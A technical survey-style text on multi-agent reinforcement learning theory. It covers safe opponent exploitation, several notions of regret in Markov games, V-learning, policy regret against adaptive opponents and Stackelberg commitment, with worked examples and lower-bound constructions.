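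Longer matches helped. With a detector better suited to them, the learner acted against 1 of the 12 slightly flawed opponents in ordinary Leduc after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. In the larger game, it acted against 0, 1 and 4. Even at 5,000 hands, its average gain there was only 0.007 chips per hand, whereas an exact best response would have earned 0.38.

An opponent's big mistakes are also hard to find if they happen in rare situations. Li and Huang built three opponents for the larger game that lost at least 1.30 chips per hand to a best response. The learner gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation in which they made mistakes came up too rarely. The learner keeps playing its near-equilibrium policy until it has enough evidence, so a slow start reduces its gains without lowering its floor.

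### Why a wrong model can't lower the floor

A policy's floor depends on the policy and the rules of the game. The learner uses its model of the opponent to choose which policy to consider, but not to calculate whether it may use that policy. If a policy's exploitability is 0.1, no opponent can hold the learner more than 0.1 below V* on average, even one who knows the policy and chose its earlier play to mislead the learner.

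Li and Huang tested this with an opponent who first pretended to have a weakness and then played a best response to the learner's policy. The learner lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a budget. Against an opponent who played a best response in every hand, the learner lost at most 0.0633 chips in a single hand, which matched the exploitability it had computed for that hand. Without a budget, the average loss was 1.79. Across the three games, the learner's expected loss stayed within the computed limit, apart from a small numerical tolerance, in all 36,000 hands that Li and Huang checked.

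Other methods make safety depend more on the opponent model. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* covers matrix games and stochastic games with a fixed number of stages. It describes the opponent by a set of policies that very probably contains the true one, so the learner's expected return is above the minimax value with high probability. If the opponent changes its policy after the set has narrowed, the new policy could fall outside the set.

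The check protects the learner only if the learner knows the game's rules and plays exactly the policy it checked. The floor is also lower than V*. With a budget of 0.15, the learner could lose 120 chips over 800 hands and 240 over 1,600, whereas Müller and colleagues' limit on the total loss doesn't grow with the length of the match.

### Why the check needs a small game

To compute a policy's exploitability, the learner must consider every way an opponent could respond. This takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc and about 22 in Liar's Dice. Solving for the policy takes much longer, 4 to 35 seconds in the three games. Both calculations go through the entire game, so the time grows with its size.

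In a Markov game, the learner can compute a Markov policy's floor by backward induction if it can list all the states and knows the transition probabilities. If it has only estimated the probabilities, it must lower the computed floor to allow for errors in the estimates.

Training an exploiter isn't enough in larger games, because it gives only a lower bound on exploitability and the learner needs an upper bound. Li and Huang leave for future work approximate methods that never understate a policy's exploitability and run fast enough for full-size poker.

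## Regret against an opponent who changes between episodes

Suppose now that the learner doesn't know the game's transition probabilities, and that the opponent may switch policies between episodes. Before episode k, the learner fixes a Markov policy μₖ and the opponent fixes a Markov policy νₖ, which can depend on everything that happened in earlier episodes. The learner sees the states, its own actions and its rewards. It may or may not also see the opponent's actions, and this difference matters a great deal.

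Over K episodes the learner's total expected return is the sum of V(μₖ, νₖ). Its regret is a benchmark total minus this sum. Three benchmarks are in common use:

- **Nash-value regret** uses K·V*, the total from earning the minimax value in every episode.
- **External regret** uses the largest total that any single policy μ would have earned against ν₁, …, ν_K, with the opponent's play held fixed.
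- **Empirical Nash-value regret** uses K·V^emp, where V^emp is the minimax value of a restricted game. In each state, the opponent may use only the action probabilities that it used there in one of the K episodes.

Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced the empirical version in February 2026. They compute V^emp by backward induction:

V^emp(s) = max over x of min over k of Σ over a and b of x(a) · νₖ(b | s) · [ r(s, a, b) + Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a, b) · V^emp(s′) ]

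This is Shapley's operator with γ = 1 and a shorter list of options for the opponent.

### Rock, then paper

Liu, Wang and Jin use rock-paper-scissors to show how much the benchmarks can differ. The opponent plays rock for K/2 rounds and then paper for K/2 rounds. Each round is an episode with one state and one step. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

| Benchmark | Policy that earns it | Total |
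|---|---|---|
| Nash value | Each action a third of the time | 0 |
| Empirical Nash value | Paper 2/3, scissors 1/3 | K/3 |
| Best fixed policy | Always paper | K/2 |
| Best reply in each round | Paper, then scissors | K |

For the empirical value, the opponent can choose only rock or paper. If the learner plays paper with probability p and scissors otherwise, its expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against rock and 1 − p against paper. Both equal 1/3 when p = 2/3.

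Always playing paper does better than this mixture because the opponent played rock half the time. The mixture earns 1/3 per round however the opponent divides its time between rock and paper. If the opponent had played rock in only a third of the rounds, always playing paper would have earned K/3, the same as the mixture.

A learner who plays uniformly at random has zero Nash-value regret here, but its external regret is K/2. A learner who always plays paper has zero external regret and a Nash-value regret of −K/2. Negative Nash-value regret is normal against a weak opponent, as *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective* (2023) points out for the average-reward version. A learner with low Nash-value regret has therefore earned at least about the Nash value on average, but it may not have exploited the opponent at all.

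The standard in the last row of the table is too demanding for general use. Against an opponent who picks at random in every round, no learner can expect a payoff above 0, but the best replies in hindsight would have won all K rounds.

Unlike policy regret, none of these totals accounts for how the opponent reacts to the learner. If the opponent switched to paper because the learner kept playing paper, the figure of K/2 leaves out how the opponent would have played against another policy.

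### How the three regrets are ordered

For any learner and any opponent,

Nash-value regret ≤ empirical Nash-value regret ≤ external regret.

The learner's own total is the same in all three, so it is enough to order the benchmarks.

Backward induction shows that the value of the restricted game, V^emp, is at least the value of the full game, V*, in every state. At the last step, the two games have the same payoffs, but the opponent has fewer options in the restricted game, so the learner can guarantee at least as much. At any earlier step, the opponent again has fewer options, and by induction every next state is worth at least as much as in the full game, so the learner can again guarantee at least as much.

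For the second inequality, let μ^emp be the policy that plays the maximising mixture x in every state. The induction that proved the minimax policy's lower bound also shows that μ^emp earns at least V^emp against each νₖ, because the minimum is taken over a set that includes the action probabilities of νₖ. Over K episodes μ^emp therefore earns at least K·V^emp, and the best fixed policy earns at least as much as μ^emp.

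If the opponent never changes its policy, the minimum is over a single policy, so V^emp equals the best-response value and empirical Nash-value regret equals external regret. As the opponent's play becomes more varied, V^emp falls towards V*.

The empirical benchmark can fall abruptly. Suppose the opponent in the example replaces a single round of paper with scissors. The opponent has now played all three actions, so V^emp drops from 1/3 to 0 and the benchmark total from K/3 to 0. Always playing paper would still have earned K/2 − 1. The empirical benchmark does not depend on how often the opponent used each policy, so a single unusual episode can remove most of its advantage over the Nash value.

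In games with several states, the opponent in V^emp can also combine choices from different episodes. Suppose the opponent in the two-stage game alternates between two policies, one that plays L then l, and one that plays R and would play r in s2. Together these policies include L and R in s1 and l and r in s2, so V^emp is 1, the same as V*. But playing A then U with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6 earns 1.2 against either policy, and always playing A then U would have averaged 1.5.

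### Why external regret is out of reach

In a game with one state and one step, standard no-regret algorithms keep external regret to the order of √K, so they would earn nearly K/2 in the rock-then-paper example. Müller and colleagues' method keeps external regret to the same order and also limits the total loss relative to V*.

With more steps, the learner could treat every deterministic Markov policy as a single action and run the same algorithms. The regret would still grow only as √K, but the bound also contains the square root of the number of policies. With two actions, two states per step and 20 steps, there are 2⁴⁰ policies, or about a trillion, so the bound is vacuous until K is at least about a trillion.

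Tian and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth if the opponent's actions are hidden. They build a combination lock, whose secret is a string of bits that stays the same in every episode:

1. Each step has two states, labelled 0 and 1. One is good and the other is bad. In every episode the opponent redraws at random which label is the good one at each step.
2. The game begins in a good or a bad state with equal probability.
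3. In a good state, one action leads to the next good state and the other to the next bad state. The correct action matches the label if the secret bit for that step is 0, and is the opposite of the label if the bit is 1.
4. From a bad state, both actions lead to the next bad state.
5. The final reward is 1 with probability ½ + ε in the good state and ½ − ε in the bad one, and otherwise 0.

The opponent needs only four actions to control the moves: keep the label, change it, change it only if the learner plays its first action, or change it only if the learner plays its second.

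A single policy that follows the secret bits averages ½ in every episode, while a learner that makes a wrong choice averages ½ − ε. The labels the learner sees are fair coin tosses whatever it does, so only the final reward helps it find the secret. This is as hard as finding the best of about 2^H slot machines when the others average slightly less. Over K episodes of H steps, the learner's external regret is therefore at least of order √(2^H · K), or of order K if that is smaller. With 20 steps, regret can keep growing in proportion to K for about a million episodes.

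The lock does not force large regret against the other two benchmarks. The opponent can always send the learner to the bad state, so V* is ½ − ε, and every learner policy earns at least that. V^emp falls to the same value once each label has marked the bad final state in some episode.

If the learner could see the opponent's actions, it could work out the lock one bit at a time. The opponent lets the learner's choice matter only in good states, so its next action would show whether the learner's last choice was correct.

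### Seeing the opponent's actions is not enough

In general, however, seeing the opponent's actions doesn't help. Suppose the opponent has a secret password of n bits. At each of the first n steps it chooses its action by tossing a coin, and it remembers the learner's action. At the last step it gives the learner a reward of 1 if the learner's actions matched the password, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees every coin toss, but the tosses are unrelated to the password, and each wrong guess rules out only one password. A Markov policy that plays the correct bit at each step would earn 1 in every episode. With 20 bits, a learner that tries the passwords one after another needs about half a million episodes on average.

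This opponent plays the same policy in every episode, and the difficulty comes from its memory within the episode. Liu, Wang and Jin prove the general result using the fact that an opponent with memory can reproduce any POMDP. Some POMDPs take exponentially many episodes to learn, so there are games with a constant number of states and actions in which the regret against the best Markov policy is at least of order min{K, 2^H}.

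An opponent without memory can be nearly as hard to learn against as one with memory. In the paper's other construction, the opponent has H Markov policies, unknown to the learner, and draws one at random before each episode. The learner therefore faces a latent MDP, whose rules depend on a hidden draw at the start of each episode, and its regret is at least of order min(K, 2^H)/H. If the opponent kept to one of those policies, the learner would face an ordinary MDP, and its regret could grow as slowly as √K.

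### When the opponent reveals its policy

The exponential term disappears if the opponent reveals νₖ after each episode. Liu, Wang and Jin's algorithm keeps a weight on every policy it is compared against. In each episode it draws a policy according to the weights, plays it, and observes νₖ. It then estimates what every other policy would have earned against νₖ, using its current estimate of the transitions plus a bonus for states and actions it has rarely tried. Finally, it raises the weights of the policies with high estimates.

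The regret grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. There are exponentially many deterministic Markov policies, but the logarithm of their number is only about S·H·log A, so the regret is of order √(H⁴S²AK), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of action pairs, H the number of steps per episode, and K the number of episodes. The opponent may use memory.

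Competing with learner policies that use memory is harder because there are far more of them. A second version of the algorithm considers only best responses to mixtures of the policies the opponent has already used. Its regret grows more slowly than K as long as the number of different opponent policies grows more slowly than √K.

Some such condition is necessary. Consider a game with one state in which the learner scores 1 if it matches the opponent's action at the last step. Before each episode, the opponent fixes its actions for all H steps by tossing a fair coin for each one. No learner can expect to score more than ½ per episode. But a policy with memory, chosen in hindsight, can use the opponent's first H − 1 actions to identify the episode and play the matching last action. With H = 20, there are 524,288 possible sequences of the first 19 actions, so in 1,000 episodes we expect only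 about one pair to share a sequence. The best policy in hindsight would therefore win almost every episode, while any learner would win about 500.

The benchmark is misleading here because the opponent's last action is a coin toss, and the hindsight policy would win only half of the next 1,000 episodes. The regret of about 500 measures how well a very flexible policy can fit random data, and it doesn't show that the learner missed a weakness in the opponent.

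Even where regret of order √K is possible, computing the learner's policies may take too long. Liu, Wang and Jin prove this for a favourable case in which the learner knows the game, the opponent draws from a small known set of Markov policies and reveals each draw, and regret is measured only against Markov policies. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for many variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each.

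Suppose the opponent secretly draws one condition, and the learner sets one variable at each step, scoring 1 if one of its choices meets that condition. A deterministic Markov policy gives each variable a fixed value, so its average return is the share of conditions it meets. All the conditions can be met together exactly when the best policy has an average return of 1. A polynomial-time algorithm with regret well below K would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

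In matrix games, two no-regret algorithms playing each other approach an equilibrium. Bai and colleagues conclude from a related hardness result that this is not an efficient way to find an equilibrium in Markov games, because no efficient algorithm is likely to have low external regret against every opponent.

### Nash-value regret when the learner sees both actions

A learner that knew the game could play a minimax policy and have no Nash-value regret. All the regret comes from having to learn the game, and a learner that sees both players' actions can estimate every reward and transition.

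Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, did this for games that continue for T steps without restarting. Their algorithm keeps the set of all transition models consistent with the data so far, picks the one in which the learner could guarantee the most reward, and plays the minimax policy for that model. It updates the set whenever the number of visits to some combination of state and actions has doubled. The learner does well unless the chosen model is too optimistic, in which case the learner's results will soon contradict the model.

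The regret grows as √T if every pair of stationary policies leads from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. It grows as T^(2/3) if the learner can always reach every state but may have to choose its actions to get there. Without an assumption like these, the opponent could permanently trap the learner in a bad state before the learner knew to avoid it.

*Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a method with regret of order √T in episodic games, where T is the total number of steps. The method assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features of the state and actions. Its regret bound depends on d but not on the number of states, so the method can handle very large games.

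Both results concern Nash-value regret. Xie and colleagues compare the learner's return with V*, the best it could achieve against an opponent who plays a best response. Tian and colleagues also classify this as the weaker kind of regret. In the introduction to *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) write that sublinear external-regret guarantees are well established for visible actions. But the visible-action papers they discuss later are those of Wei and Xie, which concern Nash-value regret, and the password example shows that external regret can be exponentially large even when the learner sees every action. This error doesn't affect their own theorems, which are about hidden actions and the empirical Nash value.

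### V-learning

If the learner can't see the opponent's actions, it can't estimate r(s, a, b) or P(s′ | s, a, b), however long it plays. V-learning avoids the need for them. Bai and colleagues invented it for self-play, and Tian and colleagues adapted it to arbitrary opponents. The learner keeps one number V(s) and one action mixture for each state, and at each step it

1. draws an action from the mixture for the current state s;
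2. observes the reward r and the next state s′;
3. moves V(s) part of the way towards r + V(s′) plus a bonus, which shrinks as visits to s accumulate;
4. treats r + V(s′) as the payoff of the action it played, and shifts the mixture towards actions that have paid well.

Step 4 is a no-regret algorithm for a single state. Over all visits to s, it earns nearly as much as the minimax mixture would have, and so at least nearly the minimax value of s. With the bonus added, V(s) stays at or above V*(s) throughout with high probability. Low external regret, which is achievable in each state, therefore gives low Nash-value regret in the whole game.

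The regret bound does not depend on the number of opponent actions, which is useful with several opponents. For example, if five opponents have ten actions each, a method that estimates every joint action has to learn about 100,000 combinations.

Tian and colleagues had to make the learner forget faster than the self-play version does. For a forgetting parameter G, the regret bound is roughly √(GK) + K/G, ignoring factors for the size of the game. With G = 1, as in self-play, the second term is proportional to K, so the bound is useless. Setting G = K^(1/3) makes both terms K^(2/3). This was the first sublinear regret bound when the opponent's actions are hidden.

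### Adapting to how much the opponent changes

Regret of order √K has long been possible against a fixed Markov opponent, so the K^(2/3) bound was too loose for opponents who change little. Liu, Luo and colleagues closed this gap in February 2026 with a version of V-learning that divides the visits to each state into epochs, each 1 + η times as long as the last. At the end of an epoch, the learner recomputes V(s) from that epoch alone and restarts the no-regret algorithm. With a smaller η, the learner forgets old data faster because each epoch is a smaller share of all the visits so far.

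Their bound on empirical Nash-value regret is roughly ηC + √(K/η), where C measures how much the opponent varies. C is the sum over steps of the total variation distance between the opponent's action probabilities and a fixed reference mixture that would hold the learner to V^emp in that state. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of actions.

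If the opponent never changes, C is 0, and a constant η gives external regret of order √K. If C is positive, the best η gives regret of about √K + (CK)^(1/3), which is of order K^(2/3) when C is proportional to K.

In the rock-then-paper example, the reference mixture is rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. Rock is at distance 2/3 from this mixture and paper is at distance 1/3, so C = (K/2)(2/3) + (K/2)(1/3) = K/2. This gives a bound of order K^(2/3), even though the opponent changed only once.

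The final algorithm therefore also detects switches. Against a fixed opponent, the learner's estimated returns can exceed its actual returns by only a limited total. If the excess passes that limit, the opponent must have changed, and the algorithm restarts. With L − 1 switches, the regret is of order √(LK). The algorithm achieves the smaller of the two bounds without knowing C or L. In the example, L is 2, so the learner earns at least K/3 minus a term of order √K.

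### Why local value estimates lag

The regret bound was still K^(2/3) when the opponent changed in every episode. The November 2026 paper by the same four researchers shows that this is a real weakness of V-learning with epochs. It occurs because each state's estimate changes at its own pace.

In a two-step game, the learner first chooses between a safe state, which always pays 1, and a risky state, whose payoff the opponent decides. Suppose the learner visits the risky state in each of a million episodes, and it pays 1 in the first 990,000 and 0 in the last 10,000. The running average of its payoffs is still 0.99 at the end. If the learner passes this running average back to the first step after each episode, the values passed back over the last 10,000 episodes total only about 50 less than they would have without the change, while the learner's actual payoffs total 10,000 less. The learner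 therefore has almost no reason to switch to the safe state.

Faster forgetting shortens the delay but makes the estimates noisier. Suppose the learner uses only the latest W visits. It loses about W points before it notices a change. It also relearns its mixture K/W times and loses about √W points each time, or K/√W in total. The two losses are equal at W = K^(2/3), where each is about K^(2/3). Liu, Luo and colleagues prove that for every fixed η there is a two-step game, with an opponent who changes at most once, in which the Nash-value regret of epoch V-learning is at least K^(2/3)/192.

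### Reaching √K

The November algorithm judges complete tables of values instead of updating each state's value separately. A table assigns a number to every state, and the algorithm considers every table on a fine grid. Each table has a weight, and for each table and state the learner keeps a separate action mixture. In every episode the algorithm

1. chooses, for each state, how to blend the mixtures of the different tables;
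2. plays the blended policy;
3. checks, for each table, whether the reward plus the table's value for the next state was at least the table's value for the current state;
4. lowers the weights of tables that promised too much, and shifts each table's mixtures towards better actions.

One of the tables contains the minimax values, up to rounding. These values never need to change, because the expected reward plus next-state value under the minimax mixture is at least V*(s) whatever the opponent does. The learner's target is therefore fixed, so it does not need to discard old evidence.

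Choosing the blend in step 1 is the difficult part. If the learner follows different tables at consecutive states, the value estimated at one state may not match the value used at the next. Always following the most optimistic table would avoid this, but the learner might then rely heavily on tables with little weight, which provide very noisy information. The algorithm balances the two problems by preparing for the worst way a hidden opponent could move the game.

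The resulting bound on empirical Nash-value regret is of order H^(3/2)·S·√(AK), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the total number of states across all steps and A is the number of actions available to the learner. It holds with high probability against any opponent, even one who sees μₖ before choosing νₖ. By the ordering of the regrets, the same bound applies to Nash-value regret. No algorithm can improve on the √K rate, because even learning an ordinary MDP incurs regret of that order. Ignoring the other factors, √K is 1,000 after a million episodes, and K^(2/3) is 10,000.

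The number of tables can reach (HK + 1)^S. With ten states, ten steps and a million episodes, that is about 10⁷⁰, and the algorithm must store a weight for every table. V-learning stores only a few numbers for each state and action. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √K regret against every opponent is an open problem, so for all but very small games, the practical worst-case guarantee with hidden actions is still K^(2/3) regret.

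## Benchmarks for an opponent who reacts to the learner

External regret holds the opponent's actual play fixed, but the opponent may have played that way because of the learner's choices. If a shop's rival cut prices only after the shop did, the shop can't tell from its sales record what it would have earned by keeping its prices up.

### The two-stage game with a reacting opponent

Suppose the players repeat the two-stage game for many episodes. If the learner opened the previous episode with A, the opponent plays R, and if the learner opened it with B, the opponent plays L and then l. We can ignore the first episode because it hardly matters over a long run.

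A learner using the minimax policy opens with A half the time, so the opponent plays R in half the episodes and L then l in the other half. The learner averages 1 against both. Against the same sequence of opponent moves, A then U would have averaged ½ · 3 = 1.5, while B would have averaged 1, so A then U is the better choice in hindsight. But if the learner played A then U every time, the opponent would play R every time and the learner would earn 0.

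To find the best fixed policy, let the learner open with A with probability p and always play U in s2, where this opponent only ever plays l. The learner meets R in a share p of the episodes and averages 2(1 − p) in them. In the rest it meets L then l and averages 3p. Its overall average is

p · 2(1 − p) + (1 − p) · 3p = 5p(1 − p),

which is largest at p = ½, where it equals 1.25.

A learner who remembers its own last opening can do much better. After A it expects R, so it plays B and earns 2. After B it expects L then l, so it plays A then U and earns 3. Alternating between the two openings earns an average of 2.5. No strategy does better, because an episode that repeats the previous opening always earns 0.

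| Benchmark | Average per episode | Policy that earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of the minimax policy | 1 | Minimax policy |
| Best fixed policy in hindsight, against the minimax learner's record | 1.5 | A then U, if the opponent had not reacted |
| Best fixed policy, counting reactions | 1.25 | A half the time, always U |
| Best response with memory | 2.5 | A then U and B in turn |

The best fixed policy, counting the opponent's reactions, earns at least the floor if the minimax policy is among the policies compared. The best response with memory earns at least as much as the best fixed policy. The hindsight figure has no fixed place in this order. Here it is too high, because no fixed policy can earn 1.5 against this opponent, but in other cases it is too low.

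### Policy regret

Policy regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy counting reactions. Suppose the opponent has a rule fₖ that turns the learner's policies up to episode k into its own policy for that episode. Over K episodes, the learner's policy regret is

max over μ of Σ over k of V(μ, fₖ(μ, …, μ)) − Σ over k of V(μₖ, fₖ(μ₁, …, μₖ)).

In the first sum, the opponent reacts to a learner who played μ from the start. External regret would instead use fₖ(μ₁, …, μₖ) in both sums.

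The term *policy regret* comes from *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012). They point out that external regret describes an odd situation in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual actions while the learner secretly plays others. They credit Merhav and colleagues with bounding policy regret in 2002 for opponents with limited memory, in problems where the learner sees what every action would have earned.

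Arora, Dekel and Tewari also warn that a learner can lower its external regret without earning more, by provoking replies that make all the alternatives look bad. The two-stage game has a mild case of this:

| Learner | Earns | Best fixed policy in hindsight | External regret per episode | Policy regret per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A then U | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Always B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.25 |
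| Minimax policy | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A with probability 0.5, always U | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.6, always U | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Alternates A then U with B | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.25 |

Raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6 eliminates the external regret. The learner earns 0.05 less, but the opponent plays R more often, which lowers the hindsight benchmark by 0.3.

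If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, a learner in a repeated game can keep policy regret low by batching. It repeats each chosen action for τ rounds and passes only the average payoff to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. Only the first m rounds of each batch are affected by actions from earlier batches. Over T rounds, the algorithm's regret is about √(τT), and the affected rounds add at most mT/τ. Setting τ = T^(1/3) makes both terms grow as T^(2/3). With a million rounds, each batch is 100 rounds long. Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that no algorithm improves on this rate when the payoffs can also change over time.

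In the two-stage example, the learner's three relevant fixed plans (A then U, A then D, and B) each earn 0 when repeated. A learner who batches them therefore earns almost nothing, far below the floor of 1, even though it has almost no policy regret against the best of the three. Low policy regret protects the learner only if the comparison includes randomised policies such as the minimax policy.

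### Opponents who play a best response

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to Markov games. In its setting, the opponent chooses its policy in each episode knowing the learner's policy for that episode. An important special case is an opponent who ignores the past and always plays a best response to the learner's current policy.

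In a zero-sum game, an opponent who best-responds to every policy limits the learner to that policy's worst-case value. The best fixed policy therefore earns the Nash value V*, so policy regret equals Nash-value regret.

In a general-sum game, the best fixed policy earns the Stackelberg value, the most the learner can get by committing to a policy and letting the opponent respond. The learner is the leader and the opponent the follower. With one state, Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the learner's payoffs are

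| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Learner plays 2 | 1 | 3 |

The opponent prefers action 1 if the learner plays 1 more than half the time, and action 2 if the learner plays it less than half the time. Whatever the opponent does, the learner earns more by playing 1 than by playing 2, so at equilibrium both play 1 and the learner earns 2. But if the learner commits to playing 1 with probability p below ½, the opponent answers with 2 and the learner earns 3 + p. At p = ½ the opponent is indifferent. If it breaks the tie in the learner's favour, as the usual definition of the Stackelberg value assumes, the learner earns 3.5. Without relying on that assumption, the learner can play 1 with probability 0.49 and earn 3.49.

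External regret is a misleading benchmark in this game. When the opponent keeps playing 2, it compares the learner's payoff with the 4 that always playing 1 would have earned if the opponent's actions stayed the same. But a learner who switches to always playing 1 gets 2, because the opponent switches too.

Commitment can also lower the payoff the learner is guaranteed. The mixture with p = ½ guarantees only 1.5, whereas always playing 1 guarantees 2. Garrido-Merchán notes that commitment works only if the opponent can observe it. An opponent who sees only actions has to estimate the mixture from their frequencies. In the earlier game with actions T and B, the equilibrium and security policies both earn ½ at equilibrium. A learner who commits to T 74 per cent of the time earns 0.74, because the opponent prefers Left whenever T's probability is below 75 per cent. But the opponent would need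 roughly 7,700 rounds to tell 74 from 75 per cent with a margin of two standard errors. If the learner plays T 70 per cent of the time, it still earns 0.7, and the opponent needs only about 340 rounds.

A learner acting as leader can do at least as well as at any Nash equilibrium by committing to its equilibrium policy, provided the opponent breaks ties in the learner's favor. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) notes that the best commitment in a matrix game can be computed in polynomial time. For each opponent action, a linear program finds the learner's best mixture among those to which that action is a best response, and the learner picks the best of these mixtures. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) measures a player's shortfall from the value of the best commitment as Stackelberg regret.

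With several states, solving one state at a time no longer works, because what the learner commits to do later affects what the opponent does now. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the leader's best memoryless deterministic policy is NP-hard. The paper turns the leader's problem into an MDP, but each state of that MDP has to describe all the follower's best responses to the commitments made so far.

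### When both kinds of regret can be low

Low external regret and low policy regret can be incompatible. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* with payoffs that depend on the learner's current action and its previous two. If the previous two were the same, the learner gets ½ for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it gets 0 whatever it does. Repeating one action forever earns ½ per round, the most any fixed action can earn. But the other action would have given 1 in every round, so external regret grows by ½ per round. A learner who alternates has no external regret, because both actions give 0 in every round, but its policy regret grows by ½ per round.

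The conflict disappears in a two-player game if both players use stable no-regret algorithms. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that each player's policy regret then grows more slowly than T. An algorithm is stable if changing the record of the last m rounds would barely change its play. Standard algorithms are stable when m is small compared with √T.

However, their theorem measures only what the learner would have gained by deviating for m rounds, which is too short for a stable opponent to respond. In Garrido-Merchán's game, two such players settle on action 1 and the learner earns 2 per round. If the learner had always played 2, the opponent would have learned to answer with 2, and the learner would have averaged close to 3. So the theorem doesn't rule out a fixed policy that would have done better in the long run.

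### Opponents who never forget

Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than K against every adaptive opponent. The proof adapts one by Arora, Dekel and Tewari, and the two-stage game illustrates the idea. If the learner opens the first episode with A with probability at least ½, the opponent can play its equilibrium policy forever after seeing A, and R forever after seeing B. After opening with A, the learner earns 1 per episode whatever it does, but always playing B would have earned 2 per episode. Its expected policy regret is therefore at least about K/2. If the learner is more likely to open with B, the opponent can play its equilibrium policy after B, and L then l after A. Always playing A then U would have earned 3 per episode.

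The learner has no external regret once the opponent plays its equilibrium policy, since every learner policy earns 1 against it. In this case, the hindsight benchmark is lower than what the best fixed policy would have earned.

Learning against an opponent who reacts is difficult because one early choice can have permanent consequences the learner couldn't foresee. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent's reply depends only on the learner's last m policies. This assumption is realistic for a program that resets between matches or keeps a short window of data, but less realistic for people who hold grudges or an algorithm that learns from all its past data.

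### Opponents who change their rule

Limiting the opponent's memory isn't enough by itself to avoid exponential lower bounds on policy regret. An opponent who ignores the learner has no memory, so policy regret equals external regret and, as Nguyen-Tang and Arora show, the lower bounds for external regret still apply.

They therefore also require the opponent to be stationary, meaning that it responds to the same m policies in the same way in every episode. A fixed program satisfies this. A learning opponent usually doesn't, unless we count everything it has learned as part of its memory, which may then be unbounded.

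### Opponents who answer similar policies differently

Even a stationary opponent with m = 1 can make learning very slow. Suppose the opponent rewards the learner only for playing one secret deterministic policy. As in the password example, each wrong guess rules out only one candidate. With five states, ten steps and two actions, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic Markov policies, about 10¹⁵, and the learner may have to try nearly all of them. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, low external regret becomes possible, but the search is no faster. The learner sees only how the opponent responded to the policy it played, not how the opponent would have responded to another.

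Nguyen-Tang and Arora rule this out by assuming consistency. If two learner policies use the same action probabilities in a given state and step, a consistent opponent responds to both with the same action probabilities there. (With m above 1, the condition applies to sequences of m policies.) The learner then has to learn one reply for each state, step and action, instead of one for each complete policy. In the game with 2⁵⁰ policies, that means 100 replies to learn.

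For m = 1, their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. From the opponent's observed actions, it keeps a set of plausible action probabilities for every state, step and learner action.
2. It computes the highest value each policy could have, given these sets and the uncertainty about the transitions.
3. It plays the policy with the highest such value, and updates its estimates.

Policy regret then grows as √K, the best possible rate. For larger m, the opponent reacts to a mixture of old and new policies after each policy change, so the learner has to change policies rarely. It plays each new policy for m − 1 episodes without recording anything, then collects data. The regret still grows as √K, but the learner must know an upper limit on m, and the regret bound gets worse if some reachable states are rarely visited.

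*Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) extends the √K rate to large games in which the learner can generalise from one situation to others.

### Is consistency plausible?

Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested opponent, because playing optimally against a known policy requires it. The argument holds in games with one state and one step, but fails in longer games. Suppose the opponent can end a zero-sum game at once, giving the learner 1, or move to a state where the learner takes either 2 or 0. A best-responding opponent ends the game if the learner would take 2, and moves on if the learner would take 0. The opponent's first move therefore differs even though the learner plays the same first step in both cases, so the opponent is not consistent.

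Consistency therefore excludes opponents who plan ahead using the learner's whole policy, as a best response in a Markov game usually requires. Their results also allow small departures from consistency, with a penalty proportional to K, but not an opponent who switches completely from one action to another. The condition fits opponents who react to the learner's behaviour in each state separately, such as those who maximise their own immediate reward. It also fits the reacting opponent in the two-stage game if we assume it would always play l in s2.

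The algorithms are also limited because their stated bounds compare the learner only with deterministic Markov policies. Against a best-responding opponent in the two-stage game, every deterministic policy earns 0, so a learner who always earned 0 would have no policy regret. Nguyen-Tang and Arora say their results extend to other policy sets, and a fine grid of mixtures would bring the benchmark close to V*. But the learner would have to estimate the opponent's reply to every mixture in the grid, at every state and step.

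### Competing with policies that use memory

Policy regret compares the learner with a single policy repeated in every episode, so it does not reward anticipating the opponent's reactions as the alternating learner does. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter measure that compares the learner with strategies that react to the history, against an opponent who reacts too. By this measure, the minimax learner in the two-stage example falls short by 1.5 per episode instead of 0.25.

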